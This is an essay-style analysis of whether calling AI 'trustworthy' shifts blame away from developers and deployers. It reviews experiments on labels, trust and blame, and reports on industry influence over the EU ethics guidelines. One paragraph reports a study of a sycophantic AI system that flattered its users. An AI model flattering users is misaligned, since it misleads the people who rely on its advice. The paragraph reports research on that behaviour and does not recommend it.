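Strict liability only partly answers Matthias, who mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. A law can make a careful producer pay without showing that the producer did anything wrong. Rathkopf and Heinrichs give a better answer about blame. Writing about strange errors, they argue that engineers can be to blame for poor testing or concealment even if they could not have foreseen the error. Developers also decide whether to release a system that keeps learning, and what limits to set on its behaviour. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. By that reasoning,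 a developer that calls a system "trustworthy" when it should warn of the dangers is more to blame for an accident.

That leaves cases where the developer tested carefully, warned buyers, and could not have foreseen the error. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Daniel Tigard denies that even these cases leave a responsibility gap. If neither the machine nor any human can appropriately be blamed, it is a mistake to demand that somebody take the blame. This seems right, but the executive might still deserve compensation and an explanation. *Find the Gap* recommends that the people who design and use such systems become more answerable to those they affect, to improve future conduct rather than settle past blame. They could be answerable in this way even if they had no control over the particular error.

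### Implication, effect and use

When critics say that "trustworthy" moves responsibility away from developers, they might mean that the word implies developers are less responsible, that readers conclude this from it, or that organisations use it to avoid blame. Each claim could be true without the others, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Calling a system trustworthy does not strictly imply that its developer is less to blame if it fails. Someone can say, "This system is trustworthy, and if it fails, its developer is entirely to blame," without the contradiction involved in calling a number even and denying that it is divisible by two. The word might still suggest that the developer is less to blame, much as "some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there. But a speaker can cancel that kind of suggestion, for example by adding "in fact, they all have".

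We need experiments to find out what readers conclude. Researchers could describe the same failure to two groups, call the system trustworthy for only one of them, and ask how much each group blames the system, the developer and the deployer. Participants should rate each party separately. If they had to divide 100 points of blame among the three, blaming the system more would automatically mean blaming the others less, which is the assumption the experiment is supposed to test. The results could also contradict the critics, because people might take "trustworthy" as a promise and blame a developer more for breaking it.

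Freiman reviews criticisms by Bryson, Sutrop, Ryan, and co-authors Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong, and describes the feared effect on readers in more detail than Ryan does. Freiman argues that people who call AI trustworthy risk attributing human traits to it, whether it is a single device, such as a voice assistant, or a large system that they come to regard as something like an institution. They then attribute responsibilities to it, and the people who design, audit and maintain it escape proper moral and legal scrutiny. Each step is a prediction about how people behave, but Freiman supports it with philosophical arguments rather than observations.

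The critics in Freiman's review also disagree about whether the term has to be misleading. Rieder, Simon and Wong think trustworthy AI is possible in principle if we count the people behind a system as part of it. Among other conditions, they require these people to disclose how the system works and what its goals are, including any financial interests. Understood this way, the term would direct attention to developers. But Rieder, Simon and Wong distrust the effort to sell trustworthy AI as "a ready-made label or brand".

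The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, complains that guidelines add to the confusion about what people can reasonably expect from AI systems and their developers. He may be right, but he does not measure how confused the guidelines' readers are.

The claim that organisations exploit the word "trustworthy" needs evidence from their conduct, such as contracts, lobbying papers, court filings and statements after accidents. This evidence would have to show that an organisation used the word to avoid responsibility for something, and ideally that it succeeded.

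After a failure, a company is more likely to produce a certificate or self-assessment as evidence that it was careful than to blame a system it had called trustworthy, since the failure undermines that description. Under Bryson's rule, where proof of due diligence ends liability, this defence might work. The label would then have protected the company without anyone blaming the machine, so critics could be right about how organisations use the word even if every step of the reconstructed argument about blame fails.

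### A lender's screening system

Suppose a vendor sells a lender a program that screens loan applications. In its brochure, the vendor calls the program trustworthy and promises that it wrongly refuses only 1% of applicants who would have repaid. Over the next year, 10,000 such applicants apply, and the program refuses 300 of them instead of the promised 100.

We can describe this as a failure by the system, the vendor or the lender:

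| Description | Questions it prompts | Who can answer them |
|---|---|---|
| The system wrongly refused 300 people | What caused the errors? Would an update fix them? | Engineers, mostly the vendor's |
| The vendor sold a program with three times the promised error rate | How did the vendor measure the 1%, and on whose applications? Has it warned its other customers? | The vendor |
| The lender refused 300 people who would have repaid | Did the lender test the program on its own applicants? Could they appeal? Who will reconsider their applications? | The lender |

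All three descriptions are true, and an inquiry that begins with the system can go on to examine the vendor and the lender. But if it stops at the system, the program may be improved while 300 people still have no loan.

"The system failed" can also describe cases in which different parties are to blame. The vendor may have tested the program only on people with salaries and concealed this from a lender with many self-employed customers. Or the vendor may have disclosed this, and the lender ignored the warning. Or both may have been careful, but a sudden recession made past income a poor predictor of repayment. In that case nobody may be to blame for the first mistakes, although the lender would be to blame if it went a year without looking for them.

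Holding the vendor to its promised rate addresses only part of the harm. The program wrongly refused 300 applicants, 200 more than that rate allowed, but nobody can tell which 200 because all 300 suffered the same kind of mistake. Even if the program had worked exactly as promised, 100 people would still have missed out on loans they should have had. Matthias similarly argues that a statistic about how often lifts perform well does not settle who is responsible when one doesn't. The vendor made its promise to the lender, so the applicants have to look mainly to the lender for an answer.

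The logs Bryson recommends would show which data the program used and how it scored each applicant, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because that person never got the loan. To estimate how often the program wrongly rejects people, the lender would have to re-examine refusals by hand or lend to a random sample of rejected applicants. A lender that took "trustworthy" to mean that it need not check might never do either. The label could then protect both companies from blame, because nobody would have noticed the harm.

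### The accountability requirement in the EU Guidelines

Defenders of the term can reply that accountability is one of the seven requirements in the EU Guidelines, and that Ryan himself quotes the passage on it. Under the Guidelines, a system counts as trustworthy only if there are ways to hold people responsible for what it does.

This is a good answer to the claim that "trustworthy" suggests the system takes the blame, at least where the expert group uses the word. The requirement also gives critics a standard to hold companies to. If the vendor calls its program trustworthy and then refuses to explain how it arrived at 1%, it fails the standard that made the word attractive.

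The reply is much weaker against the claims about readers and organisations. The lender's managers read the vendor's brochure but probably not the Guidelines. The Guidelines are voluntary, so the vendor can call its system trustworthy in the brochure without meeting any of the seven requirements.

Even specialists who want "trustworthy" to cover developers can leave them out when writing briefly. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2024) describe trust in a technology as reliance on it together with trust in its supplier. They conclude that the trustworthiness of an AI system should include that of its developers and of the professionals who use it. But when they contrast trust with trustworthiness in the same article, they call trustworthiness simply "a property of the AI system". A lender's manager skimming a brochure could easily understand the term that way too.

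## Experiments on wording, trust and blame

The most relevant experiments do not directly show that the word "trustworthy" changes whom people blame, so they leave open whether it would lead that manager to blame the vendor less. Some vary a label such as "trustworthy" but report its effects on trust, not blame. Others measure blame or outrage but vary something else, such as whether the story presents the system as a tool or an agent, or whether an employee or an algorithm made the mistake.

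Psychologists usually measure such effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.4, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the lower-scoring group about 61% of the time.

### The label itself

Dorsch and Deroy (2024) tested the effect of the two labels in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*. In an online experiment, 478 people read a text presenting guidelines for either trustworthy AI or reliable AI, then judged three scenarios and filled in a questionnaire about accepting AI in cars. The label made no significant difference to their judgements of the scenarios, but people who had read about "trustworthy" AI expected it to be easier to use and rated it as more benevolent.

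This is the right comparison because Ryan would use "reliable" instead. Benevolence is also close to the goodwill that affective accounts of trust require. The result therefore supports the first step of the effect Freiman describes, that people attribute human traits to AI, but not the later steps about responsibility.

Even the first step is uncertain. Trustworthiness doesn't make a car easier to use, so the word may have given people a better impression of everything they were asked about. The lack of an observed effect on the scenarios is also weak evidence that there was none, because an experiment like this, with about 240 people in each group, would miss a small effect (*d* = 0.2) about four times in ten.

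Companies can also display a trust label or seal. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes mixed evidence on whether these increase users' trust in AI. One study found an increase, but Wischnewski and colleagues found no evidence of one. They suggest that labels matter most for moderately trustworthy systems and less for very good or very bad ones. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing their result. Both findings concern trust before anything has gone wrong, so they don't show whether a seal would protect a company afterwards.

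*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a larger and more recent experiment, which tested labels meant to lower trust. In it, 2,610 people judged an AI system that tended to flatter its users. They saw no label, a notice that the system was AI, or a warning about either its sycophancy or the impact of sycophancy. The plain notice made no detectable difference. The two warnings lowered moral trust slightly (*d* = 0.18 and 0.16) and trust in the system's performance even less (0.11 for both). The researchers had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 were too small to matter. The warnings also had little effect on how far the system's advice swayed people. A label can therefore change how people rate a system without much change in how they respond to it, which is a reason not to infer too much from the benevolence ratings.

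### Human-like descriptions

If "trustworthy" works by making AI seem human, other human-like language should have similar effects. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, invented 16 products, including a drone, a language tutor and a program for diagnosing skin conditions. They wrote two short descriptions of each, one using human-like words such as "know", "decide" or "tell" for what the product does, and one avoiding them. The 954 participants saw pairs of similar products, one described in each way, and chose which they would trust more for their own use or which would give users better output.

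The human-like description made almost no difference overall. When choosing for themselves, people picked the product described that way 2,544 times and the other 2,441 times (51% against 49%, *p* = 0.14). They preferred the human-like versions of recommendation programs and personal assistants, but in the first of two rounds they preferred the plain versions of the drones. When Inie and colleagues changed the kind of human-like language in the second round, people still preferred the human-like personal assistants, so the type of product may matter more than the type of wording. But the researchers ran many separate comparisons, and a few would probably look significant by chance.

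Participants' comments suggest why the wording mattered so little. Many distrusted both products and chose the one that could do less harm, for example because it dealt with hobbies rather than money. Others preferred a product if they assumed a human was in charge of it.

The choice of noun may matter more. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-made images, cites earlier research which found that calling a decision-making system an "algorithm", an "automated system" or "artificial intelligence" affected how fair and trustworthy people thought it was. These effects also concern trust rather than blame, and people can trust a product more without blaming its maker any less when it fails.

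### A tool or an agent

To study blame, we need cases in which several people contributed to an outcome. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, for $432,500, advertising it as the creation of an artificial intelligence. The Paris art collective Obvious, which had selected and printed the picture, kept all the money, though it had apparently reused code by 19-year-old Robbie Barrat with few changes.

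In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether this way of talking about AI affects whom people hold responsible. In their main experiment, 320 people recruited online read about an artist making a picture with software that a technologist had built. Half read that the software was a tool called ImageBrush that followed the artist's instructions. The others read that it was SARA, which planned and envisioned artworks with "minor help" from the artist. The picture then either sold for $400,000 or led to a $400,000 fine for breaking copyright law. Participants rated each party's responsibility separately on a scale from 1 to 7.

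As expected, people who read about SARA held the software more responsible. They also held the technologist more responsible and the artist less. The test statistics Epstein and colleagues report convert to a *d* of roughly 0.3 for the software, 0.35 for the technologist and 0.4 for the artist. The pattern was the same for the sale and the fine.

This result fits poorly with Ryan's argument, because the technologist is the developer and the artist, who used the software, is more like a deployer. If the same pattern held for the job-ranking program, describing it as an agent would lead people to hold the bank less responsible and the software company more responsible. The result also counts against the assumption that there is a fixed amount of blame, since people held both the software and its developer more responsible.

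But the artist also did less of the work in the SARA version, so it was reasonable to hold the artist less responsible. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of human-like language from the effect of what the software did. Their experiment shows that people respond to an account of who did what, and a company that controls that account could mislead them, but it does not show that a single word would have the same effect.

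### When an algorithm makes the mistake

Another group of experiments keeps the harm the same and varies whether a person or an algorithm caused it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments on discrimination in hiring. In most of them, either a human-resources specialist or a program gave women applying for technical jobs lower scores than men. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments on mistakes that damage a brand, including a defect that led to a recall of 4.8 million cars.

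| What participants rated | Participants | Algorithm at fault | Person at fault | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discrimination, 0–100 (Bigman and colleagues) | 770 | 61.1 | 73.4 | 0.42 |
| Outrage at the company after the discrimination, 0–100 (Bigman and colleagues) | 458 | 64.5 | 60.2 | Not significant |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination, 0–100 (Bigman and colleagues) | 225, all men | 49.1 | 66.6 | 0.61 |
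| Responsibility of the algorithm or employees for the car defect, 1–7 (Srinivasan and Abi) | 251 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 0.39 |
| Attitude to the car brand, higher is better (Srinivasan and Abi) | 251 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.25 |

People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. Bigman and colleagues found the same in five replications, with effect sizes between 0.26 and 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest sample, 1,503 people in the UK, so the typical effect is probably modest. People seem to react this way mainly because they think an algorithm is less likely to be prejudiced.

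The evidence that this protects companies is weaker. In the experiment on outrage at the company, before people heard about any discrimination, they objected more to the company that used an algorithm than to the one that used a specialist. The news then raised outrage less at the company with the algorithm (by about 41 points, compared with 49), but people ended up at least as angry with that company. Another experiment, with 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, found slightly less outrage at an algorithm (*d* = 0.34), but the employees were about equally likely to think that the company should apologise, audit itself and try to hire more women, whether or not it had used an algorithm.

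The liability result is the largest in the table, but it concerns a type of claim under US civil-rights law that requires proof of intent. Participants who thought an algorithm had no prejudiced intent may have been applying the legal test as the researchers explained it. They might still have supported compensation on other grounds.

These comparisons suggest that a company can benefit from having a machine make its mistakes, whatever the machine is called. Some of the experiments also varied how the algorithm was described, so they are more relevant to the word "trustworthy".

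Srinivasan and Abi told 372 people that an investment firm had lost its customers' money. People rated the firm higher when an algorithm made the mistake (4.3) than when a manager did (3.6). When the algorithm was named Charles, the rating fell to 3.7 and most of the advantage disappeared (*d* of about 0.28 between the named and unnamed algorithms). It isn't clear why. The name hardly made participants more likely to see the source of the error as human, so it may not have worked by making the algorithm seem human.

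In another of their experiments, 310 people read that Twitter had shown users offensive posts by mistake. People judged Twitter less harshly for an algorithm's mistake than for its employees', but not if they read that the algorithm used machine learning and learned from past data (*d* of about 0.36 between the two algorithms). These participants judged the company more harshly when its algorithm could learn, whereas Matthias thought nobody could fairly be blamed for the mistakes of learning machines. Attitude to a brand is only a rough measure of blame, though, because people can dislike a company for many reasons.

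Bigman and colleagues varied the language more thoroughly. Some of the 737 participants read that a hiring algorithm was a tool that computed information, and others read that it was "just like a human being" and formed its own tastes and opinions. It discriminated against women in both versions. The human-like description made the algorithm seem more prejudiced (*d* = 0.43) but left outrage almost unchanged, at 51.8 compared with 52.1. The researchers suggest that two effects cancelled out, because people are angrier at prejudice but more forgiving of something that seems human. That explanation depends on a statistical model, and the experiment did not test it directly.

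Information about the developer had a much clearer effect. In an experiment with 783 people, some read that the software company behind the algorithm was known for treating women badly, and others read that it was known for treating them well. Outrage at the same discrimination averaged 5.8 out of 7 in the first group and 5.0 in the second (*d* = 0.79). It averaged 5.5 among people who were told nothing about the developer. People readily take a program's makers into account when they know something about them, which makes it more troubling that guidelines rarely treat the developer's record as a reason for trust.

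### What people believe about AI

These ratings are difficult to interpret if people do not fully believe what they say about machines. Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, considers whether public bodies can defend the term "trustworthy AI" by arguing that ordinary people already think of AI in human terms. The evidence is mixed. People punish robots that admit wrongdoing, accept their apologies and hold them partly accountable for mistakes. But they return an AI's favours less than a stranger's, and stop cooperating when they learn that their partner is a bot. Brain scans also show less activity in areas associated with thinking about other minds when people deal with robots than with humans.

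Deroy prefers to explain how people think about AI through the anthropologist Dan Sperber's idea of half-understood beliefs. Two other possible explanations are that people count AI as an unusual kind of human, or that they have created a new category for it. Sperber's idea can be seen in an animist who believes that dead spirits watch the living, that watching requires eyes, and that spirits have none. These beliefs conflict, but the animist holds the first as the right thing to say about spirits and does not work out what follows from it. Similarly, people may say that a driverless car made a mistake and agree that only something with intentions can make mistakes, yet deny that the car has intentions.

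Deroy concludes that public bodies cannot justify the term "trustworthy AI" by claiming that it matches what people think. If people only half understand these beliefs, official use of the term might reinforce a way of thinking that they cannot reconcile with the rest of what they know. Deroy supports this warning with philosophical argument and research on related behaviour, but does not measure how official documents affect readers.

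The same idea also weakens the case against the term. Someone who accepts that AI is trustworthy without working out what follows may never conclude that its developer is less to blame. Deroy's later experiment with Dorsch fits this explanation, since the label affected ratings of benevolence but not judgements about particular scenarios. It also fits more ordinary explanations: the label created a vague good impression, or the experiment was too small. Better experiments would measure what practical consequences participants expect, as well as their ratings. A participant who gives the job-ranking program 5 out of 7 for responsibility might still expect the bank to apologise and the software company to pay.

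### From "agent" to "trustworthy"

"Agent" describes what a system does, whereas "trustworthy" is a judgement of how well the system does it. We can call a car's brakes trustworthy without thinking that they plan anything. So findings about agents apply to "trustworthy" only if that word also makes a system seem more like an agent. The main evidence that it does is the increase in perceived benevolence that Dorsch and Deroy found.

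Even if the findings carry over, they give little support to the claim that readers will blame developers less. In the art experiment, participants held the developer more responsible when the software was described as an agent. Naming an algorithm made people judge the company more harshly, and describing one as human-like made no overall difference to outrage. The result for the artist suggests that deployers have more to gain, although it may reflect the facts of the story more than its language. These experiments can show at most that organisations have a motive to exploit the word. Bigman and colleagues note that blaming the algorithm could protect a company's reputation.

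Most of these experiments also used short stories about invented products or companies, and people who use chatbots every day or delegate work to AI agents may react differently. The 2026 experiment on warning labels is closer to current use, but it concerns advice rather than blame.

The word "trustworthy" could still help developers in a way the critics have not emphasised. People were less outraged by a discriminatory algorithm when its makers had a good reputation, and calling a system trustworthy might give its makers some of the same benefit. Readers would still be aware of the developer, but they would think well of it. The word could also make people angrier when something goes wrong. Bigman and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may be angrier when a company known for social responsibility behaves unethically.

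## The charge that the term serves industry and government

If calling a system trustworthy makes people think well of its makers, companies have a reason to use the word, and so do governments that want people to adopt AI. Whether they use it for that reason and whether it works are separate questions. Suppose the company that sells the job-ranking program wants to prevent a law on hiring software. A memo in which its managers decide to talk about trustworthy AI for that purpose would be evidence of motive. Evidence of use would be its lobbyist telling legislators that they needed no law because the program was trustworthy. There would be evidence of effect only if the legislators dropped or weakened the law as a result.

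Critics usually call such conduct *ethics washing*: using the language of ethics to win approval or avoid regulation without changing one's behaviour. The EU Guidelines are the best case to examine, because several people who worked on them have publicly described the process.

### Metzinger and the drafting of the EU Guidelines

Metzinger made the accusation in April 2019, in the week the Guidelines came out. His *Ethics washing made in Europe* called the text a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on its subject. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints some of his reasons. He argued that machines cannot be trustworthy, and that an untrustworthy company or government with good, robust AI would behave unethically more effectively. He concluded that the story of trustworthy AI is really about "developing future markets", with ethics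 debates serving as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy.

Metzinger is right that robust technology does not make a dishonest company safer. But the expert group also required trustworthy AI to be lawful and ethical, so a company that used a robust system unethically would not meet the group's definition. The inference about markets is a claim about motive, which needs separate evidence because people can adopt a confused phrase without intending to sell anything.

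Companies had a large part in the work. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, which is based on interviews with members, counts 23 company representatives among the 52 experts, or 26 including lobbying associations, and only four experts in ethics. In an answer to the European Parliament, the European Commission (2022) put the final membership at 50, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia and ten from civil society and public bodies. It said the group needed companies of different sizes and sectors because it had to advise on investment as well as ethics. This is a good reason to include many companies, though it is weaker as a justification for including so few ethicists. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) cites internal documents showing that the Commission had first planned for more civil-society experts and fewer from companies.

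The best-documented dispute concerned *red lines*, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, to define them. According to Klöver and Fanta, their proposed red lines included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic facial identification, and covert AI systems. Industry representatives then pressed for changes, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Metzinger told EUobserver that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, had instructed him to remove "non-negotiable", and that industry members had threatened to leave if the word stayed.

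The document kept some of the substance. Smuha quotes passages in which the group wrote that certain rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, a system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger therefore overstates it when he says that the document contains no non-negotiable principles. The document also lists autonomous weapons, the tracking of individuals and covert AI systems as "critical concerns". But the change still mattered, because a developer can always argue that its facial-recognition system respects human dignity, and that argument would not help against a list of prohibitions that named facial recognition.

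Smuha defends the process by arguing that the group adopted its text by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views. All the members signed, although each had the right to write a dissent. However, consensus makes it easier to block a proposal than to pass one, so it helped members who wanted to take something out. Sometimes those members were academics rather than industry representatives. Klöver and Fanta report that a section on long-term risks, such as machines developing consciousness, shrank to a footnote after the academics Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw. The group also rejected a proposal by Google's representative to copy part of Google's own ethics guidelines, according to EUobserver.

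However, EUobserver found that at least nine of the academics and civil-society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Floridi, whose Oxford laboratory had received money from Google and Microsoft, replied that funders did not influence his work.

These disputes show that industry influenced the Guidelines, but they were not about the word "trustworthy". Critics of the December 2018 draft did object to that word, because they thought trust belongs between people. Smuha reports that the group responded by adding the passage that extends "trustworthy AI" to everyone who develops, deploys and uses a system. This suggests that the group was not trying to hide those people.

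### Why organisations want people to trust AI

Companies that sell AI want people to use it. Krüger and Wilson (2022), in *The problem with trust*, add that machine-learning systems need large amounts of data, much of which comes from their users, so a trusting population provides these companies with data as well as customers.

Krüger and Wilson examined over 100 publications on AI and society, including 65 journal articles and 29 government strategies and white papers. They used *critical discourse analysis*, which examines what a text's wording takes for granted and whose interests this serves. They found that writers often treat trust as something people should give blindly, because AI is coming anyway. Others treat it as a resource to extract or a means of creating economic value. The Nordic Council of Ministers, for example, called trust "a type of gold" for the Nordic countries. The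 Norwegian government hoped in its AI strategy that trustworthy AI would be an advantage in global competition, and a Belgian coalition warned that without public trust, innovation is "off the table".

These quotations are good evidence of governments' motives, and they are consistent with Reinhardt's finding that most guidelines treat trust as a means to something else. They are weaker evidence of companies' motives, since the sample included only two reports from industry consultancies. Krüger and Wilson acknowledge that they chose the sample selectively. They also claim that this way of writing about trust is becoming more common, but they do not compare how often it occurs in earlier and later publications.

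Wanting people's trust for economic reasons is not sinister. The German government hoped that strict data protection would build citizens' trust in AI and so give German companies an advantage. A baker who uses good flour to keep customers has the same kind of motive, and the customers still get good bread. The motive is more worrying if an organisation can win trust more easily than by deserving it. Gulati (2026), in *Earned, Not Manufactured*, argues that this is possible with chatbots, because human-like cues and design choices can make people trust them whether or not they meet any standard.

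### A word that rival groups can share

The EU expert group was open about its commercial motive, writing that it wanted producers of AI to get "a competitive advantage by embedding Trustworthy AI" in their products. *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (Stamboliev and Christiaens, 2024) quotes this passage in a close reading of the Guidelines and the group's June 2019 policy and investment recommendations.

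Stamboliev and Christiaens take their main idea from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. An *empty signifier* is a word whose meaning stays open so that groups who disagree can unite behind it. This is close to the "boundary object" in *The epistemologies of trust*, except that in Laclau's theory one group always dominates the others. Companies can read "trustworthy" as robust, lawyers as lawful, and ethicists as ethical. Stamboliev and Christiaens think the word succeeded in bringing these groups together, but on industry's terms, so they do not consider it meaningless.

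They argue from the wording of the guidelines that the expert group takes the spread of AI for granted and brings in ethics afterwards to limit the damage. The group discusses conflicts between ethical principles, but not between ethics and profit. For instance, when a program that Amazon used to sift job applications turned out to be biased against women, fairness conflicted with the company's interest in cheap screening. The group's self-assessment questions, such as "Did you carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment?", also address managers and mostly suggest consulting people inside the organisation.

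The point about profit is the most convincing. If the bank stops using an unfair ranking program, it has to pay recruiters to read the applications, and a guideline that leaves out this cost leaves out a main reason for breaking it. The claim that the group never questions whether to build a system is harder to accept, because the group says that some systems should not proceed. The questions addressed to managers may show whom the group had in mind, but they also make clear that the assessment is the managers' job, which counts against the charge that the term hides developers' responsibility.

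Stamboliev and Christiaens note that industry needs ethicists' approval, which gives ethicists some bargaining power. They recommend that ethicists openly contest what "trustworthy" means. Metzinger had already done something like this in 2020, a year after calling the idea nonsense. He and Coeckelbergh accepted in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the term has conceptual problems, but called the continued emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable". They also used the term to criticise a company, writing that "Facebook AI is not Trustworthy AI".

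That article responded to the Commission's White Paper on AI, a policy document of February 2020. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh complained that the Commission had kept the ideal of trustworthiness but removed any substantive ethical position, which suggests that the term can stay in use after its ethical content is gone. Ethicists can also gain from talk of trustworthy AI. The expert group had proposed 720 professorships in AI ethics, and Metzinger and Coeckelbergh regretted that the Commission had ignored the proposal.

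In *The trustification of AI* (2024), Bareis looks beyond one or two documents to four things on which trust in AI depends: how human a system seems to its users, the network of people and companies behind it, the rules that govern it, and the stories people tell about it. Bareis argues that EU policymakers use "trustworthy AI" to make a struggle between conflicting interests look like a consensus, and that they never define trust. This last claim is wrong about the Guidelines, whose glossary defines trust, but it fits the AI Act better. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that the Act promotes trustworthy AI without setting any explicit goal for human trust.

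Bareis's account of the term's political use relies on a passage from Stamboliev and Christiaens, so we should not count the two analyses as independent evidence. Bareis adds that the strategy could fail, because people who discover that an agreeable word was hiding a fight over power may come to distrust regulators as well as companies. Bareis wants policymakers to keep the term but give it more content, and to explain trade-offs openly, for example when a fairer system is less accurate.

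A term can be vague without anyone having planned it. *The epistemologies of trust* attributes the lack of a definition to people's different worldviews, and this explanation fits the published texts as well as deliberate vagueness does. Minutes or emails in which someone defended the term *because* it was vague would help to decide between the two explanations. The closest evidence is Metzinger's description of the Guidelines as "deliberately vague". He was in a position to know, but he was describing the whole text, not this term in particular.

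### Claiming trust and disclaiming control

A vague word might be useful to companies without helping them escape blame. But Lewis, Marsh and Pitt (2021), in *AI vs "AI"*, directly accuse the people who market AI as trustworthy of also claiming that it is "beyond the control" of its creators once it leaves the shop floor.

Lewis and colleagues treat the use of "AI" in marketing as a *speech act*, an utterance that does something, as "I promise" does. They argue that calling a simple program AI encourages people to see it as a separate mind, which makes it harder to hold whoever deploys it to account. In one of their examples, a call-centre company proposed to watch its home workers through webcams with an "artificial intelligence system". Lewis and colleagues say that this system would only classify images and check whether workers were breaking rules. Another example is the algorithm that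 British officials used in 2020 to assign grades to final-year school students. The public protested that the algorithm had got it wrong, although it had almost certainly done what people designed it to do.

These examples concern the words "AI" and "algorithm". Lewis and colleagues do not report that anyone called either system trustworthy, and they name no company that made both claims about one product. The grading case is stronger evidence for Bryson's worry that people will use machines as scapegoats than for Ryan's worry about the term "trustworthy AI".

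Still, they describe a pattern worth looking for, where a company promises trustworthiness in its brochure but disclaims control in its contract. Such a company would be trying to benefit from a commitment it has not made. Marks (2026) argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that fiduciary law, which governs relationships like that of trustee and beneficiary, exists to prevent this kind of opportunism.

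A clearer case of an industry body using the expert group came in July 2020, when DIGITALEUROPE (2020), an association whose members include the largest technology companies, announced that the group had found European citizens "well protected from potential harm or discrimination". It said that the main obstacles to innovation in health care, manufacturing and government were a lack of skills, data and infrastructure. The association had an interest in this conclusion. Klöver and Fanta had reported the year before that it saw little need for stricter laws. But the announcement drew on the experts' authority, and the association could have done the same if they had written about "reliable AI".

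Evidence about lobbying has a similar limitation. Bareis cites leaked documents showing how technology companies argued for lighter regulation in Brussels, but the companies don't mention trustworthiness in the arguments that Bareis quotes. They argue that large companies are irreplaceable, that the lobbyists are defending small businesses and consumers, and that Europe must win a race with China.

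María Angel describes a harm that does not depend on anyone's intentions. *The Legal Life of Trust*, Angel's 2026 paper based on policy documents and legal doctrine, traces the word "trust" through three areas of technology policy. Privacy lawyers used it to argue that companies holding people's data should owe them special duties. Online platforms used it to name the "Trust & Safety" teams that moderate content. In both areas, the thing to be trusted was an organisation, on which the law could impose obligations. In AI policy, it became the AI system. Angel argues that audits, benchmarks and similar methods reinforce this change because they test how systems perform, not how institutions behave.

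According to Angel, this plays down two features of trust, the power of the trusted party and the vulnerability of the person who trusts. For example, an auditor could measure how often the job-ranking program misjudges applicants without asking how many employers use it. If most of them do, an applicant whom it misjudges may be unable to find work, and the company that sells it has great power over people who have never heard of the company.

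This is a good account of what technical tests leave out, but lawmakers can call AI trustworthy and still impose duties on the organisations that build and use it. Applying the word to companies again would not be enough. Angel accepts that critics of the earlier privacy proposals were right that talk of trust made corporate power look legitimate, and recommends examining the wider system that allows AI to spread.

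### Whether the term delayed the law or prepared it

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that companies engage in ethical debate to postpone or prevent legislation, and that politicians, too, sometimes use ethics as a substitute for regulation. One documented delay seems to fit this description, though it was temporary. In November 2018 the expert group suspended its discussion of possible laws for fear that the Guidelines would not be ready on time, but it still published its policy recommendations on schedule in June 2019.

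Smuha answers the charge of ethics washing by saying that the Commission had asked the group for non-binding guidelines, so critics who wanted binding rules were blaming the wrong people. When commenters complained that the draft blurred ethics and law, she writes, a small "legal task force" separated the legal obligations in the text from the ethical ones. It also stressed that nobody could escape existing law by following the Guidelines. In the final version, the group says it does not intend the Guidelines to replace present or future regulation, or to deter it.

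Such a statement is easy to make, and companies could still use the Guidelines as an argument against legislation. The group's recommendations of June 2019 are better evidence, because they include measures that many companies would rather avoid. According to Smuha, the group called for the EU to explore binding rules on the "critical concerns" and to consider making traceability, audits and advance oversight compulsory for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reports that the group also advocated risk-based governance, the approach the AI Act later took. But Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who shared responsibility for drafting the recommendations with the head of DIGITALEUROPE, later described the part on regulation to EUobserver as "rather watered-down".

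EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also lists helping to prepare legislation among the group's official tasks. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose legislation within 100 days of taking office as Commission president, but the Commission published the White Paper first and did not propose the Act until April 2021. The ethics debate does not seem to have caused the delay. The trial of the self-assessment questions, which Smuha praises as a chance to learn before rushing to regulate, had ended before the White Paper appeared. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh complained in Tagesspiegel Background that the Commission had published the White Paper without waiting for the expert group to finish. They thought its best proposal was to assess high-risk AI systems before companies could sell them.

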